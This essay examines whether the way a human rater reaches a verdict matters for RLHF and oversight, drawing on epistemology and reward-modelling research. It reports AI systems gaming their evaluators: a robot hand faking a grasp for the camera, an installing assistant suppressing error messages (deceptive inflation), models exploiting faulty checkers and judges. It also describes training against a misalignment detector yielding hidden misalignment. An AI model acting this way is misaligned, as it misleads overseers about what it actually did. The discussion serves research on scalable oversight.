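# Whether the route to a belief affects its value as a training or oversight signal

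## What human judgements do in training and oversight

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgement in two ways. During training, people grade or compare a system's outputs, and the developers adjust the system to produce more of what those people approved. In oversight, people's judgements inform decisions about whether to release the system, correct it or shut it down. In both cases, the record usually contains a verdict, such as "this answer is correct" or "I prefer this one", but little or nothing about how the person reached it.

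Two people review a program written by a language model, together with a paragraph explaining how it works, and both mark it "correct". One ran the program on a set of test cases, while the other found the explanation convincing and ran nothing. Their beliefs have the same *content*, which is what a belief says, regardless of how or why anyone holds it. They differ in *route*, the process that formed the belief: checking, reasoning, testimony, persuasion, copying, or chance. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief's history matters once its evidence is known. The narrower, practical question is when a difference in route should change what a developer does with a verdict, and what happens if the developer ignores it.

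The *evaluator* is the person or model whose judgement the developer uses, and a *rater* is an evaluator paid to label outputs. A verdict is a *training signal* when the developer uses it to change the system so that it does more of what the evaluator approved. It is an *oversight signal* when it helps someone decide whether to trust, correct or stop the system. One verdict can be both. For example, a reviewer's verdict that a program is correct might clear the program for use and also go into the next batch of training data.

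### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard way of training on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good answers that people have written. Then they show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Where several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists this as a separate step because it matters so much.

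The developers next fit a *reward model* to these comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r, that predicts how much raters would approve. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

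The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 88% when the gap is 2. Fitting the model means choosing the r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from its starting point (the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the departure). Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and that without the penalty the language model may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of getting better.

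The formula uses only which response won, not how the rater reached that judgement. Even the strength of a preference is usually lost. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, points out that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting. The resulting number combines the quality of the answer with any effects of the rater's psychology, the interface or the framing of the question. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that the pipeline treats each rater's response as the report of a preference the rater really has.

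Suppose raters compare a wrong program that has a polished explanation with a correct program that has a terse one, and choose the wrong program three times out of four. The fitted model will then give the wrong program a reward about 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and reinforcement learning will treat that gap like any other.

### The same verdict at two strengths

The standard measure of how much evidence a reviewer's "correct" verdict provides is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the verdict is if the program is correct than if it is wrong. Two identical verdicts can provide very different amounts of evidence, as some invented figures show. Suppose the program is equally likely to be correct or wrong before review, and both reviewers approve 90% of correct programs. The tester also approves 10% of wrong programs, because the tests miss their faults. The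 persuaded reviewer approves 70% of wrong programs, because the model explains them nearly as well as correct ones.

| | Approves correct programs | Approves wrong programs | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance of correctness after approval | Chance of correctness after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| Persuaded rater | 90% | 70% | about 1.3 | 56% | 25% |

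The tester's approval raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to 90%, and the persuaded rater's raises it to 56%. About nine approvals from persuaded raters would match one from the tester, but only if the raters erred independently, which is doubtful when they have all read the same explanation. On harder problems, where only one program in ten is correct, the tester's approval raises the chance to 50% and the persuaded rater's to 12.5%.

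When the persuaded rater rejects a program, the odds that it is correct fall by a factor of three (last column), a much bigger shift than an approval produces. A rater who rejects a program despite a persuasive explanation has probably noticed a problem with it. So a bad route to a belief need not make all of a rater's verdicts equally less useful, and a developer who discarded all of this rater's verdicts would lose some useful rejections.

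### Same label, same update

The strongest reason to ignore how a rater reached a verdict is that the training data don't record it, so the training algorithm can't respond to it. If one rater tests a program and another is persuaded that the same program works, their "correct" labels change the model in the same way. On this view, the developer should care how often raters err, but not how they reached any particular verdict.

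There is mathematics that makes the view stronger still. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study training in which an automatic checker, such as a test suite, does the approving in place of a reward model. They ask what happens when the checker makes random mistakes. Let p be the share of wrong answers that the system gives to some prompt. In their simplified model it changes over training as

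dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the spread of the rewards, and J is the rate at which the checker approves correct answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. Everything else on the right is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J settles the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out eventually, however noisy the checker. If it is below zero, they take over.

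The tester in the example has a J of 0.8 and the persuaded rater a J of 0.2. Both are positive, so training on either should eventually produce the same result. Late in training, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/(J × time), other things equal, so training on the persuaded rater takes about four times as long. If persuaded verdicts cost a tenth as much as tested ones, training on them still appears cheaper overall.

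Experiments give this some support. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and it went from improving to getting worse at about the point where J crosses zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, cites a model that reached 72% on a set of mathematics problems after experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But it also cites a model that collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The prediction that training will reach the same end point despite random errors also holds only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the system settles short of perfection at a point that depends on J. Since RLHF normally includes such a penalty, a weak rater probably limits how good the system becomes as well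 as slowing its training, even when the errors are purely random.

### Where the errors lie

The more serious problem is with the word "random". The argument treats the persuaded rater's 70% as a fixed property of the rater, but it also depends on the explanations the system currently writes. If the system gets better at explaining wrong programs, until the rater approves 90% of them as well as 90% of the correct ones, the likelihood ratio becomes 1, J becomes zero, and the rater's verdict no longer provides any evidence. If the wrong programs come with better explanations than the correct ones, J turns negative and training makes the system worse. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training. Knowing the route to the rater's belief gives a developer some idea of which way they will drift, because it helps the developer predict which other verdicts will be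 wrong. In this case, they are the verdicts on wrong programs with good explanations, which training rewards the system for producing.

The "same label, same update" argument holds for a single verdict, which produces the same update however the rater reached it. But a training run consists of many verdicts, and two raters who agree about today's program can disagree about the programs the system will write after a thousand updates.

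In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the general point with a checker whose faults they controlled. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker erred at random, the models learned more slowly but reached much the same accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. The model's true accuracy stalled when the word was "Certainly" and fell almost to zero when it was "python". Gupta and Joshi report the latter result as 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

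The outputs show why the two words had such different effects. With "Certainly!", the model kept doing the arithmetic and put the word in front. When the word was "python", it began writing computer code with a made-up result underneath, because answers containing that word tended to look like that. The damage therefore depended on the behaviour that accompanied the trigger and on how often the model initially produced the trigger, and the overall error rate was a poor guide to it. In a variant where the checker accepted near misses, the experimenters halved the range of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the true value. This made the result worse, because training now favoured consistent overshooting (or undershooting).

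False rejections did much less harm than false approvals. When the checker refused every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The persuaded rater in the example mostly makes false approvals, the more harmful kind of error.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people, because the experiments concern automatic checkers with planted faults, and Gupta and Joshi mostly leave reward models fitted to human preferences out of their survey. Natural faults can also be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined wrong programs that pass a test suite in actual use. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the false approvals raised the training score by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps of training. A fault seems to matter only if the system can produce what triggers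 it often enough for the reward to reinforce it. The system may not hit an obscure gap in a test suite that often, but it writes an explanation every time, so it has regular chances to trigger errors in how explanations are judged. The closest case in the survey is a language model judge that scored phrases too highly when they sounded like the start of careful reasoning. When a system was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

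Testing is not a safe route in itself. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that, for 28.5% of the tasks it tried in a well-known programming benchmark, found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. A tester's errors lie in what the tests don't cover, and a system under enough pressure may find them too. Knowing the route helps people decide where to look for errors. They can check the coverage of the tests when a judgement rests on testing, and look for well-explained failures when it rests on an explanation.

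### Evidence, teaching and authority

Asking whether the route to a judgement matters raises three separate questions: how good the judgement is as evidence, what rewarding it teaches the system, and whether it deserves authority, meaning that developers should follow it even where they disagree. A judgement can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

A test that gives good evidence about a system can still be a poor training signal. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer whose training methods produce an aligned system (one that aims at what its developers intend) only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the developer applies the test only after training and discards the systems that fail, half of those that pass will be aligned.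 If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and the test is easy to get around, the figure probably stays near 10%, because training mostly turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The post compares this with trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence works well enough, but advertising the sentence and the prize on a poster attracts people with a translation app.

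The post describes its second figure as a guess about how training behaves, and the division is less clean than the post suggests. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, observes that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect indicators of alignment, some better used in training and some better held in reserve. Still, the example shows that a likelihood ratio measured before training is not enough to predict what will happen once the system is rewarded for the verdict. Training also rewards what the system did, which may differ from what the evaluator thought it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting approval to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred.

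Coyne distinguishes raters who supply evidence, which gives developers a reason to *believe* something, from raters who have the authority to settle what a system should do. Developers have a reason to *act* on the second group's judgements because of who those raters are. Raters can also simply extend the developers' own views to new cases. OpenAI's researchers described an early RLHF project as "aligning to our preferences", and they screened prospective raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers.

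Raters' approval does not determine whether a program works, but a representative panel might reasonably have the final say on how bluntly a public chatbot should speak about religion. The likelihood ratio is not much help with the second question, because it needs a fact, independent of the panel's choice, that the verdict can get right or wrong. Coyne bases the panel's authority on representative selection and the developers' consent to be bound, and neither condition concerns how members formed their opinions. A rule that drops persuaded raters is sensible when the question is whether code runs, but it would need a separate defence here, since it removes people whose claim to be heard never depended on their having checked anything.

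## Whether a belief's history matters when its evidence is known

In 1961 G. A. Cohen, later a well-known political philosopher, chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask of any claim whether it was *analytic* (true because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or *synthetic* (true, if at all, for some more substantial reason, like "all bachelors are irritable"). In his second year he read an article by the Harvard philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen wanted Quine to be wrong, but he didn't want that wish to decide the question. He worked through the arguments, read what other philosophers had written, and decided that Quine was wrong.

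In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) writes that it later troubled him that philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard mostly reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Oxford mostly accept it. He could not believe this was a coincidence. He thought students at each place found the local reasons more impressive because they heard them from people they knew. So in some sense he accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

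Cohen saw the same problem in religion and politics. He imagines identical twins, separated at birth, who grow up as a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet, neither has an argument that the other hasn't heard, but each realises that with the other's upbringing she would almost certainly have the other's faith. He turns the worry into an argument, in which p and q are rival claims:

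1. It is irrational to believe p if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it to q.
2. You have no good reason to prefer p unless you can justifiably think your grounds for it better than other people's grounds for q.
3. Many people can see, if they reflect, that upbringing explains why they believe p while others believe q, and that better grounds do not.
4. Those people are therefore irrational in believing p.

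Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it. He didn't think that upbringing alone discredits a belief. People who learned as children that the earth is round would perhaps have believed it was flat if their parents had taught them that, but they can point to overwhelming grounds for their belief, and the twins can't. Cohen heard a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than he would have heard elsewhere, but this doesn't help him, since he can be fairly sure that Harvard students heard an equally deep case against it.

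### Causes and reasons

Critics often say that arguments of this kind commit the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the case for it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and chemists do not count this against the structure. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply that shares the title of Cohen's lecture, Boot similarly calls Cohen's argument fallacious and distinguishes the cause of a belief from the reason for it.

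The complaint is correct that Oxford's influence on Cohen is no evidence that Quine was right about the distinction. But Cohen was asking how confident he could be in his own judgement, and he had already granted that an inherited belief may have good grounds and may have survived reflection. He thinks that their education, rather than the quality of their grounds, explains why he and his counterpart at Harvard hold different views.

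A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both sustains the belief and is evidence for it. But a person can have a good reason for a belief without believing it for that reason. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty, but who ignores them and believes him guilty because a coin she tossed landed heads.

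Epistemologists say that the juror has *propositional* justification, because her evidence supports the claim, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because her belief is not based on that evidence. On Turri's account, a person believes for a reason when the reason causes the belief in a non-deviant way. The non-deviance condition excludes flukes, such as when a juror is so upset by the evidence that she faints, hits her head and wakes up convinced that the defendant is guilty.

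People often have several reasons at once, which makes it harder to tell what a belief rests on. In an example from Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, a woman looking at a hairless dog recognises the breed just as her friend names it. She has two independent reasons for the same belief, and it could rest on either or both. Similarly, Cohen has the published arguments against Quine, and he also had teachers whose views he respected. He can't easily tell how much each contributes to his confidence, but Harvard students drew the opposite conclusion from much the same literature, which suggests that his confidence doesn't come from the arguments alone.

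### Reliable and unreliable processes

*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) argues that no theory of justification can succeed if it ignores what causes a belief, and it finds this gap in several older theories. One of them counts a belief as justified whenever its content guarantees that it is true. But someone could believe a complicated mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning, and the theory would still count that belief as justified because mathematical truths can't be false.

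Another of Goldman's characters, Humperdink, learns a bogus rule of logic from a teacher, Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. According to the rule, any "either-or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink then comes across such a statement whose seventh part is "I exist". Nobody can believe that statement and be wrong, since a believer has to exist, but Humperdink doesn't notice this and relies on Fraud's rule. His belief is unjustified even though it is certain to be true. Goldman concluded that justification depends on the processes that start a belief and those that sustain it.

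His own theory, *process reliabilism*, makes this dependence precise. In its simplest form, as Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman* summarises it, a belief is justified if a highly reliable process produced it, and unjustified if the process wasn't reliable enough. A process is reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. Perception and memory usually qualify, while wishful thinking doesn't. Believers need not know that the process is reliable or be able to defend what they believe.

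The theory's answer for Cohen depends on how one describes the process that formed his belief. One could say that he weighed published arguments carefully, which is fairly reliable, or that he adopted his teachers' side of a question on which two equally good departments disagreed, which would make him right about half the time. Both descriptions fit him, and philosophers call this the *generality problem*. It affects any attempt to grade beliefs by their route. A description of the route is useful only if it is specific enough to separate cases where the person tends to be right from cases where the person tends to be wrong.

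Laurence BonJour raised a different objection in 1980 with the imagined case of Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, with nothing else to support the belief. Process reliabilism seems to count his belief as justified. BonJour thought it irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Reliabilists have replied that Norman's belief is unjustified because he could have reflected that people do not generally have such powers, but failed to do so.

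Whether or not the reply works, the example shows that someone else could have good reason to trust Norman's hunch even if Norman does not. For instance, a friend might have recorded his last hundred hunches without telling him and found them all correct.

### Only the present counts

BonJour's objection assumes that what a person ought to believe depends on how things look from their own point of view. Time-slice rationality narrows this to their current point of view. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging whether someone is rational, their relation to their past self is not importantly different from their relation to another person. Sarah Moss defended a similar position in 2015, arguing that a person's mental states at a given time determine what it is rational for them to believe then.

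In *Reasons without Humans*, a critical review of Hedden's book, Lenman divides the position into two claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second, *Impartiality*, is that people should give their own past and future attitudes the same role in their thinking as other people's attitudes.

Part of Hedden's case comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroyed a person and made two exact copies. It ought to be possible to say what each copy should believe without first deciding which of them, if either, is the original. The other part is a moderate form of BonJour's assumption, that rationality depends on the believer's perspective. The cost is that Hedden has to reject a standard rule for changing one's mind, *conditionalization*:

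P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Under this rule, a person who learns E should now be as confident of H as they previously were of H on the supposition that E. Hedden denies that how confident a person should be now depends on their past confidence in this way. Critics objected that rationality also governs reasoning, which takes time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden replies that there may be requirements on reasoning, but that they would derive from more basic requirements on what a person believes at each moment.

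Goldman's 1999 example shows how the two approaches disagree. Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in the science section of a good newspaper. She still believes what she read but has forgotten where she read it. Now suppose she had instead read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that too. Her present state of mind could be exactly the same in both cases. If so, a time-slice view implies that she should believe the same thing in both, whereas a reliabilist can say that only the first belief is justified.

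Cohen still has the same problem on Hedden's time-slice view, because he remembers Oxford and knows what happened to the people who went to Harvard, and those facts are part of his present evidence. Reliabilists and time-slice theorists disagree about whether a person's history can matter when the person has no trace of it, but Cohen knows his history and has to decide what to do with it.

### Evidence of one's own mistakes

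The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief need not reconsider it on learning that their upbringing led them to it, because the upbringing was just good luck. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this view would let people ignore even the plainest signs that they had gone wrong. For example, someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

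Vavova calls an influence *irrelevant* if it affected a belief but doesn't bear on its truth. Almost every belief has some influence of this kind, so a person who gave up all such beliefs would have almost none left. To find out which influences matter, she describes an experiment in which subjects watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You take part, find the evidence for pet therapy overwhelming, and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the subjects saw subliminal cues in the video and that all of them read the data as the cues suggested, but they won't say whether you were in that half.

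You can't reasonably reply that because pet therapy works and you believe it works, you must have been lucky. The experimenter can say that she is lucky not to have received the cues, because she has no particular reason to think she did. It is possible only in the way that it is possible she is a brain in a vat. You, however, have a 50% chance of having received them. For Vavova, an influence is worrying rather than harmless when it makes a mistake probable, where before it was merely possible.

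The 50% figure may not hold, because your belief is evidence about which group you were in. If you knew that the cues favoured pet therapy and that subjects without them divided evenly, then among every hundred subjects, fifty would believe in pet therapy because of the cues and about twenty-five would believe in it without them. A believer would therefore have a two-in-three chance of having received the cues. If the cues had favoured the other conclusion, a believer could not have received them. The relevant probability is how likely the influence is given that the person reached this conclusion.

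Vavova holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. She contrasts this with a stricter principle, on which people should revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. The stricter principle leads quickly to general scepticism, since nobody can show that all their faculties are reliable without using any of them. White had criticised it on these grounds and concluded that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks her weaker principle makes this concession unnecessary.

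Cohen's second premise is close to the stricter principle. It says that people have no good reason for their belief if they can't justify thinking their grounds better than their rivals'. Someone who prefers Vavova's principle can therefore reject the premise, and Cohen's general argument with it. But on Vavova's view Cohen himself should still lower his confidence, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy, both before he went to Oxford and afterwards. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one school's graduates are mostly wrong about it, and he has no independent reason to think that they are Harvard's.

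If Quine had been charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen might have had grounds to think that Harvard students were more likely than Oxford students to accept a view because of their teacher's charisma, and he could have kept his belief. Those grounds would be independent because they involve no view about analytic truth.

White also argued that worries about a belief's origins are really worries about disagreement. He considered a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White granted that this would still undermine Cohen's belief, but he thought that plausible explanations of why lead back to disagreement. Vavova answers that people whom a dictator had brainwashed in the same way would all agree, and that learning of the brainwashing should still shake their confidence. This seems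 right, because disagreement is one way to discover an error, and people whose beliefs share a source may share an error without disagreeing.

Vavova's principle seems to have the awkward consequence that more thorough indoctrination gives its victims less reason to doubt their beliefs. She imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs all depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he has nothing left to reason with, so he has no independent reason to think he is mistaken, and the principle does not require him to revise his beliefs. Vavova accepts that the principle does not address global error and argues that nobody can assess evidence while taking nothing for granted. That may stop someone inside such a system of beliefs from assessing it, but it does not stop an outsider who knows how the beliefs came about.

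### When the route adds nothing

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to handle once it is clear whose evidence is in question. Suppose an onlooker knows what someone believes, has some evidence about whether the belief is true, and wonders whether to ask how the person arrived at it. The route tells the onlooker nothing more about the truth of the belief when

P(true | belief, evidence, route) = P(true | belief, evidence)

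for every route that the person might have taken. Statisticians say in this case that the belief and the evidence *screen off* the route.

A proof that the onlooker can check satisfies the condition. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, and the onlooker multiplies the two numbers and gets 8,051. The claim is then as certain as the onlooker's multiplication, whether the person found the factors by a systematic search, copied them from a book, or saw them in a dream like Kekulé's. The person's belief doesn't matter either, since the factors would prove the claim even if the person doubted it. Goldman may be right that Nelson's confused belief in a mathematical truth is unjustified, but that doesn't matter to an onlooker who has a short proof of that truth.

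When an onlooker's only evidence is someone's verdict, the value of that evidence depends almost entirely on how the person reached it. Suppose that half the numbers on a list are prime, and someone says that one of them is not, without giving a reason. The onlooker thinks it equally likely that the person ran a test that is right 99% of the time or tossed a coin. The verdict then raises the chance that the number is not prime from 50% to 74.5%. That chance rises to 99% if the onlooker learns that the person ran the test, and falls back to 50% if the onlooker learns that the person tossed a coin.

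Most cases fall somewhere between these two. An onlooker may have every page of a long proof but be unable to follow it, or may have read the whole transcript of a trial but not be very good at judging witnesses. The route to the belief is still informative in these cases, because the onlooker can't extract everything the evidence contains. For example, it helps to know whether the proof's author checked each step. The evidence must also include how it reached the onlooker, since someone who chooses which facts to pass on can mislead without saying anything false.

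Cohen is in this intermediate position about his own belief. A perfect reasoner who had read all the arguments about analytic truth would learn nothing more about it from Cohen's education. Cohen has the arguments too, but he has to assess them using judgment he developed at Oxford, so where he studied is some evidence of how far to trust his assessment. Dworkin's advice is sound for someone who can confirm the force of the evidence without relying on the ability in question, as almost anyone can with 83 × 97. Vavova's advice suits people who can't, including nearly everyone on most disputed questions.

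So Cohen should hold his view with less confidence than the arguments seem to him to warrant, though neither Vavova's principle nor the screening-off condition determines how much less. He should lower his confidence a lot if he thinks that students nearly always adopt their department's view, and less if he thinks that many resist it. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that the worry can still provide a reason to act. For example, Cohen might ask what philosophers trained at neither university think, or whether people who moved between the two changed their minds.

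### Relying on someone else's verdict

A mathematician who has just worked through a proof doesn't need to investigate how she came to believe the theorem, because the steps are in front of her and she can recheck any that seem doubtful. A colleague who hears only that the theorem is true lacks this evidence, so as a substitute he needs to know whether she worked through the proof, skimmed it, or took someone's word for it. She would be equally likely to call a true theorem true by any of these routes, but her chance of calling a false one true depends on which she took.

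The believer may also be unable to say how they reached the belief. Sally can't remember whether she read a newspaper or a tabloid, and she may be entirely reasonable to keep believing what she does about broccoli. A friend who saw her reading the tabloid should give her opinion very little weight, but this need not be a criticism of her. Norman, conversely, may be unreasonable to trust his clairvoyance, but his beliefs are excellent evidence for anyone who knows his record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A thermometer has no reasons for its reading, but people who know it is accurate can still use it. Whether a person is rational to believe something is therefore a separate question from whether others should rely on that belief, and someone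 who collects verdicts in order to act on them mostly needs an answer to the second.

Such an onlooker needs only the parts of the history that affect how likely the verdict would be if it were wrong. Cohen jokingly asks whether Oxford might produce better beliefs than Harvard because it has better architecture, and the onlooker can safely ignore that part of the history.

A record of past accuracy can sometimes replace knowledge of the route, as it does with Norman, but only if the person forms beliefs in much the same way each time. Suppose Turri's juror reasons carefully in two out of three trials and is always right in those, but tosses a coin in the third and is right half the time. Over many trials, she is right about 83% of the time. Someone who knows only her record must give all her verdicts the same weight, which is too little for the reasoned verdicts and far too much for the coin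 tosses. If they also know when she used the coin, they can rely on her other verdicts completely.

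## Feedback from an evaluator who saw only part of what happened

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which they preferred (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). The people weren't experts and judged less than 1% of what the software did, but this was enough to teach it complex tasks. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators watching the video sometimes believed the hand was holding the object, and their approval trained the robot to keep doing this.

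An evaluator who approved a robot's fake grasp was wrong about what had happened but right about what the developers wanted. Her verdict, "this is good", has the same content as the verdict of someone who saw a real grasp from a better angle. It is also somewhat useful, because it shows that she approves of grasping, but training attaches her approval to whatever the robot actually did.

OpenAI dealt with the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. When developers notice such a problem and can improve the evaluator's view, they probably should. This is harder with an assistant that reads web pages and runs commands in the background, because its users see little of this work but can still click "thumbs up".

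### Rating what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe such an evaluator mathematically. The system goes through a sequence of states, s, which has a true value G(s). The evaluator sees only some observations, o, such as the video from one camera or the lines of a log. From these she forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability she gives to each sequence that might lie behind what she saw. She then rates what she saw at its expected value:

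V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all possible sequences s

When the evaluator compares two clips, her choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with V in place of the reward. This is a generous assumption, since real people don't weigh their beliefs so consistently. Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones they derive.

Standard RLHF ignores the evaluator's belief about what happened and fits the reward model to what the system did, as though she had seen all of it. If a given behaviour always produces the same observations, then with enough comparisons the reward model learns how good that behaviour *looks* to her.

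Suppose a grasp should score 1 and a miss 0. From the front camera, the evaluator thinks it 80% likely that the hand has the ball, so she rates the clip 0.8. If the hand in fact missed, her rating trains the reward model to give 0.8 to a miss that looks like a grasp from this camera. A real grasp that looks the same also earns 0.8, so training does not favor it over the fake. If attempts at a real grasp sometimes fail in plain view, faking one is the more reliable way to earn reward.

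Her estimate of 80% may have been good when she started, but it becomes wrong as training fills the clips with fakes. Lang and colleagues point out that the feedback would be sound, on average, if the evaluator knew exactly how the system currently behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. But such an evaluator could estimate the system's performance without watching any clips.

### Looking better and doing worse

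A system trained this way can go wrong by making its work look better than it is, or by paying too much to make good work visible. To define these failures, Lang and colleagues measure how far each behaviour looks better than it is (overestimation) or worse than it is (underestimation). They average both over everything the system does. If J is the system's true average value, J_obs is its average value as it looks to the evaluator, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the average over- and underestimation, then

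J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Compared with another system, a system shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ is higher and it looks better overall, and *overjustification* if its E⁻ is lower and its true value is lower too. Neither definition requires intent. Lang and colleagues give an everyday example of overjustification, in which a PhD student meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain her work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest on next steps, but she spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail. This leaves the adviser better informed but makes the meeting less useful.

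The main examples in "When Your AIs Deceive You" involve an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads a log. In one, the assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors, and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant skipped the installation or it failed and the assistant hid the error. When the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of such a log, the assistant learns to suppress errors, which is called deceptive inflation, because she still sees its successes and mistakes its failed installations for harmless skipped ones.

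In the other example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, and a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who doubts that the installation worked when the log doesn't mention it will teach the assistant overjustification, which here means turning on long, detailed logs that she dislikes reading but that prove the installation worked. An evaluator who too readily assumes that it worked will teach the assistant to skip the installation.

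Lang and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, at least one of the failures must occur. Suppose that each behaviour always produces the same observations, and that training finds a system that looks as good as possible but isn't one of the best. Compare it with a system that is one of the best but doesn't look as good as possible. The trained system has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

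The theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be. It doesn't apply if the best-looking behaviour is also the best, which OpenAI's white lines were meant to ensure. It also doesn't cover systems that act on the evaluator directly, for example by telling her what they did.

### Crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed

The robot hand shows how a developer could follow Lang and Forré and credit approval to what the evaluator believed she saw. Let g be the value she puts on a grasp and m the value she puts on a miss, and suppose that the developer knows neither. She saw the clip from the front camera, thought a grasp 80% likely, and rated it 0.8, so

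0.8g + 0.2m = 0.8

This equation has many solutions, so the developer can't tell from one rating how she values each outcome. She may value a grasp at 1 and a miss at 0, both at 0.8, or a grasp at 0 and a miss at 4.

Now she sees the same miss from a side camera, which shows a gap between the hand and the ball. She thinks a grasp only 10% likely and rates the clip 0.1:

0.1g + 0.9m = 0.1

Only g = 1 and m = 0 satisfy both equations. The hand missed in both clips, but the developer has still learned the value of a grasp because the evaluator thought she might be seeing one.

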